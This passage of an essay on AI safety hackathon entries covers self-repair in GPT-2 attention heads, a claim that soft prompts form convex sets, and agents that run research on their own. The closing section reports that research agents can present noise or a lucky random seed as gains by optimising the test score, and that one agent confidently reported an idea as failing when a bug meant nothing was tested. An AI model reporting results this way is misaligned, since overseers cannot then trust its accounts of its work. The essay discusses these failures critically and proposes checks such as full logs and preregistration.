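where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head adds to that logit without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

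Self-repair was common in later layers, but incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be almost zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

The way of ablating a head also mattered, because some of the self-repair came from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. LayerNorm divides by a number *S* that depends on how large the stream is. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so *S* falls to *S*′ and everything that remains gets bigger. For a head in the last layer of a suitable model, with no later components to react, the change is

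Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31.

Without the rescaling, the logit would have fallen by 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden almost two-fifths of the head's contribution, although no other head or neuron has compensated for it.

Rushing and Nanda replaced one head's output in three ways. *S* fell on 91% of tokens when they used the head's output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on every token when they set the output to zero (zero ablation). With another head, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even though the head had been helping. They recommend avoiding zero ablation where possible.

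The weekend team was therefore right that the behaviour does not depend on one kind of ablation. But its size can depend on the method, and the title doesn't reflect that. Sato, Mukobi and Govil may have been entirely right about the one task they studied, but it would be a mistake to read the title as a statement about transformers in general.

"Backup backup heads" also seem less strange now. Rushing and Nanda point out that GPT-2's backup heads copy names in ordinary text too, even without ablation. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that whichever comes first in the model does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. If so, we would expect a second set of backups. They present this explanation as speculative and note that some kinds of heads, such as induction heads, don't seem to get repaired.

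The entry was early and mostly right, which is impressive for a weekend, but it is less clear that it helped anyone. Rushing and Nanda credit the discovery of self-repair to the original research on the GPT-2 circuit, and their survey of related work does not mention the hackathon entry, although Nanda had judged it. The later papers could probably have been much the same without it.

### Soft prompts

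In January 2023, a team of nine won a prize for *Soft prompts are convex sets*, a claim they based on a few successful mixtures. Nobody seems to have tested it directly since.

The claim would not be hard to test, since a single mixture that clearly failed would refute it. A test should start by measuring how far apart the trained prompts are. If they are close together, the mixtures will work just because small changes to a good prompt don't ruin it, and this would be true of almost any set. Five prompts also give only ten pairs, so a proper test would need many more, along with mixtures of three or more prompts.

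The closest published evidence predates the entry and gives reason to doubt the team's claim. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) examined the points between two separately trained solutions to the same task. With full fine-tuning, points on the straight line between the solutions generally worked well. With adapters, which are small trained modules added to a frozen model, performance dropped significantly between solutions that started from different random weights. Soft prompts also leave the rest of the model frozen, but they are not adapters, so the team may still have been right.

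*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey et al., 2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions from ordinary text. This neither supports nor contradicts the convexity claim, since a convex set can lie anywhere.

The entry seems to have done no harm, because there is no sign that anyone relied on it. But it has not been much use as a lead either, since nobody has followed it up in almost four years, and its title is still worded as a fact.

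These two entries and the ROME project, whose warning about side effects held up well, were among the eight prizewinners. Later researchers are also more likely to return to a subject that looks promising. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how many of the other 32 entries were correct, and nobody is likely to find out for most of them.

### When an AI agent does the experiments

Time used to be a hackathon team's scarcest resource. In November 2026, METR reported that public models succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours. That is ten hours more than participants in the 2022 language model hackathon worked on average, and about half the combined hours of a team of three.

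With a success rate of one half, someone has to find out which results to keep. This is easy when there is a known answer to compare them with, as in METR's tasks, but there is no known answer for what a neuron in GPT-2 does.

A 2026 experiment shows how much an agent can do in a weekend and how hard it is to know what the result is worth. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how an independent researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders overnight. The agent repeatedly thought of an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. It tested the autoencoders on an artificial model with about 16,000 built-in features, so the features they should find were already known.

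By morning, the F1 score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional input from the researcher, it reached 0.97, as good as a classifier trained on the correct answers. One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. With this change, the autoencoder estimates which features are active, calculates what that estimate failed to reconstruct, and uses the error to correct the estimate once.

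Each training run took about 20 minutes on a single GPU, so 144 runs fit in 48 hours. Suppose random starting weights alone give the F1 score a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of 144 equally good autoencoders would typically score about 0.013 above the average. An agent that always keeps the best version could report this difference as progress.

The actual rise of 0.09 is about seven times as large, so this kind of luck is unlikely to explain most of it. Luck could easily explain the gain from the least important of the five changes, which the researcher called "very minor". A second measure, of how closely the autoencoder's features match the true ones in direction, rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84.

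A more sceptical commenter suspected that many reported gains from automated research are noise, because agents can try far more ideas than people and often optimise the test score directly. The commenter mentioned another project in which the last "improvement" was a different random seed. The researcher agreed that this study probably contained a lot of noise too, but thought the method would be worthwhile even if 90% of its output were noise, as long as the rest included something truly insightful. That seems right if someone has the resources to identify the other 10%.

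Large gains on the artificial model can also be real but fail to carry over to other models. The researcher suspected that the agent had partly adapted its solution to that one model. On real language models, the correction step seemed to make results worse at its original strength, and at lower strengths its effect was hard to tell from noise. Testing a single change properly could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. At that price, testing a dozen ideas would cost about what Apart estimates for a whole hackathon with more than 300 people.

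Agents can also reject good ideas. In one of the loops, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, and Claude confidently concluded that the idea did not work. It found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running. More recent models may do this less often, but a judge with 20 to 30 minutes per report would find such an error very hard to notice.

Judging time is already limited. Ten times as many entries as Apart received in September 2026 would take 780 to 1,170 hours to read once.

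AI agents make it much easier to rerun a notebook, try new prompts or repeat an experiment on a second model, which are the checks that weekend reports most often lack. Judging whether a test measures the right thing is harder to automate. Rerunning the pronoun team's code, for example, would not have turned up Nanda's objection to their baseline.

Agents could also reduce selective reporting, because an agent that writes a report after every attempt leaves a record of its failures. Organisers could ask teams to submit the full log with their entry. A judge who knows that a result is the best of 144 attempts can demand stronger evidence for it than for the first of two attempts.

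Another remedy is to write down the test before running it. *Preregistration* did this for a project on soft prompts, publishing the idea before it was clear whether Claude could carry it out. A hackathon team usually can't do this on Friday, because it doesn't yet know what it will find. But on Sunday morning it could write down what its explanation predicts for 20 new prompts, run them once, and report the result whatever it is.
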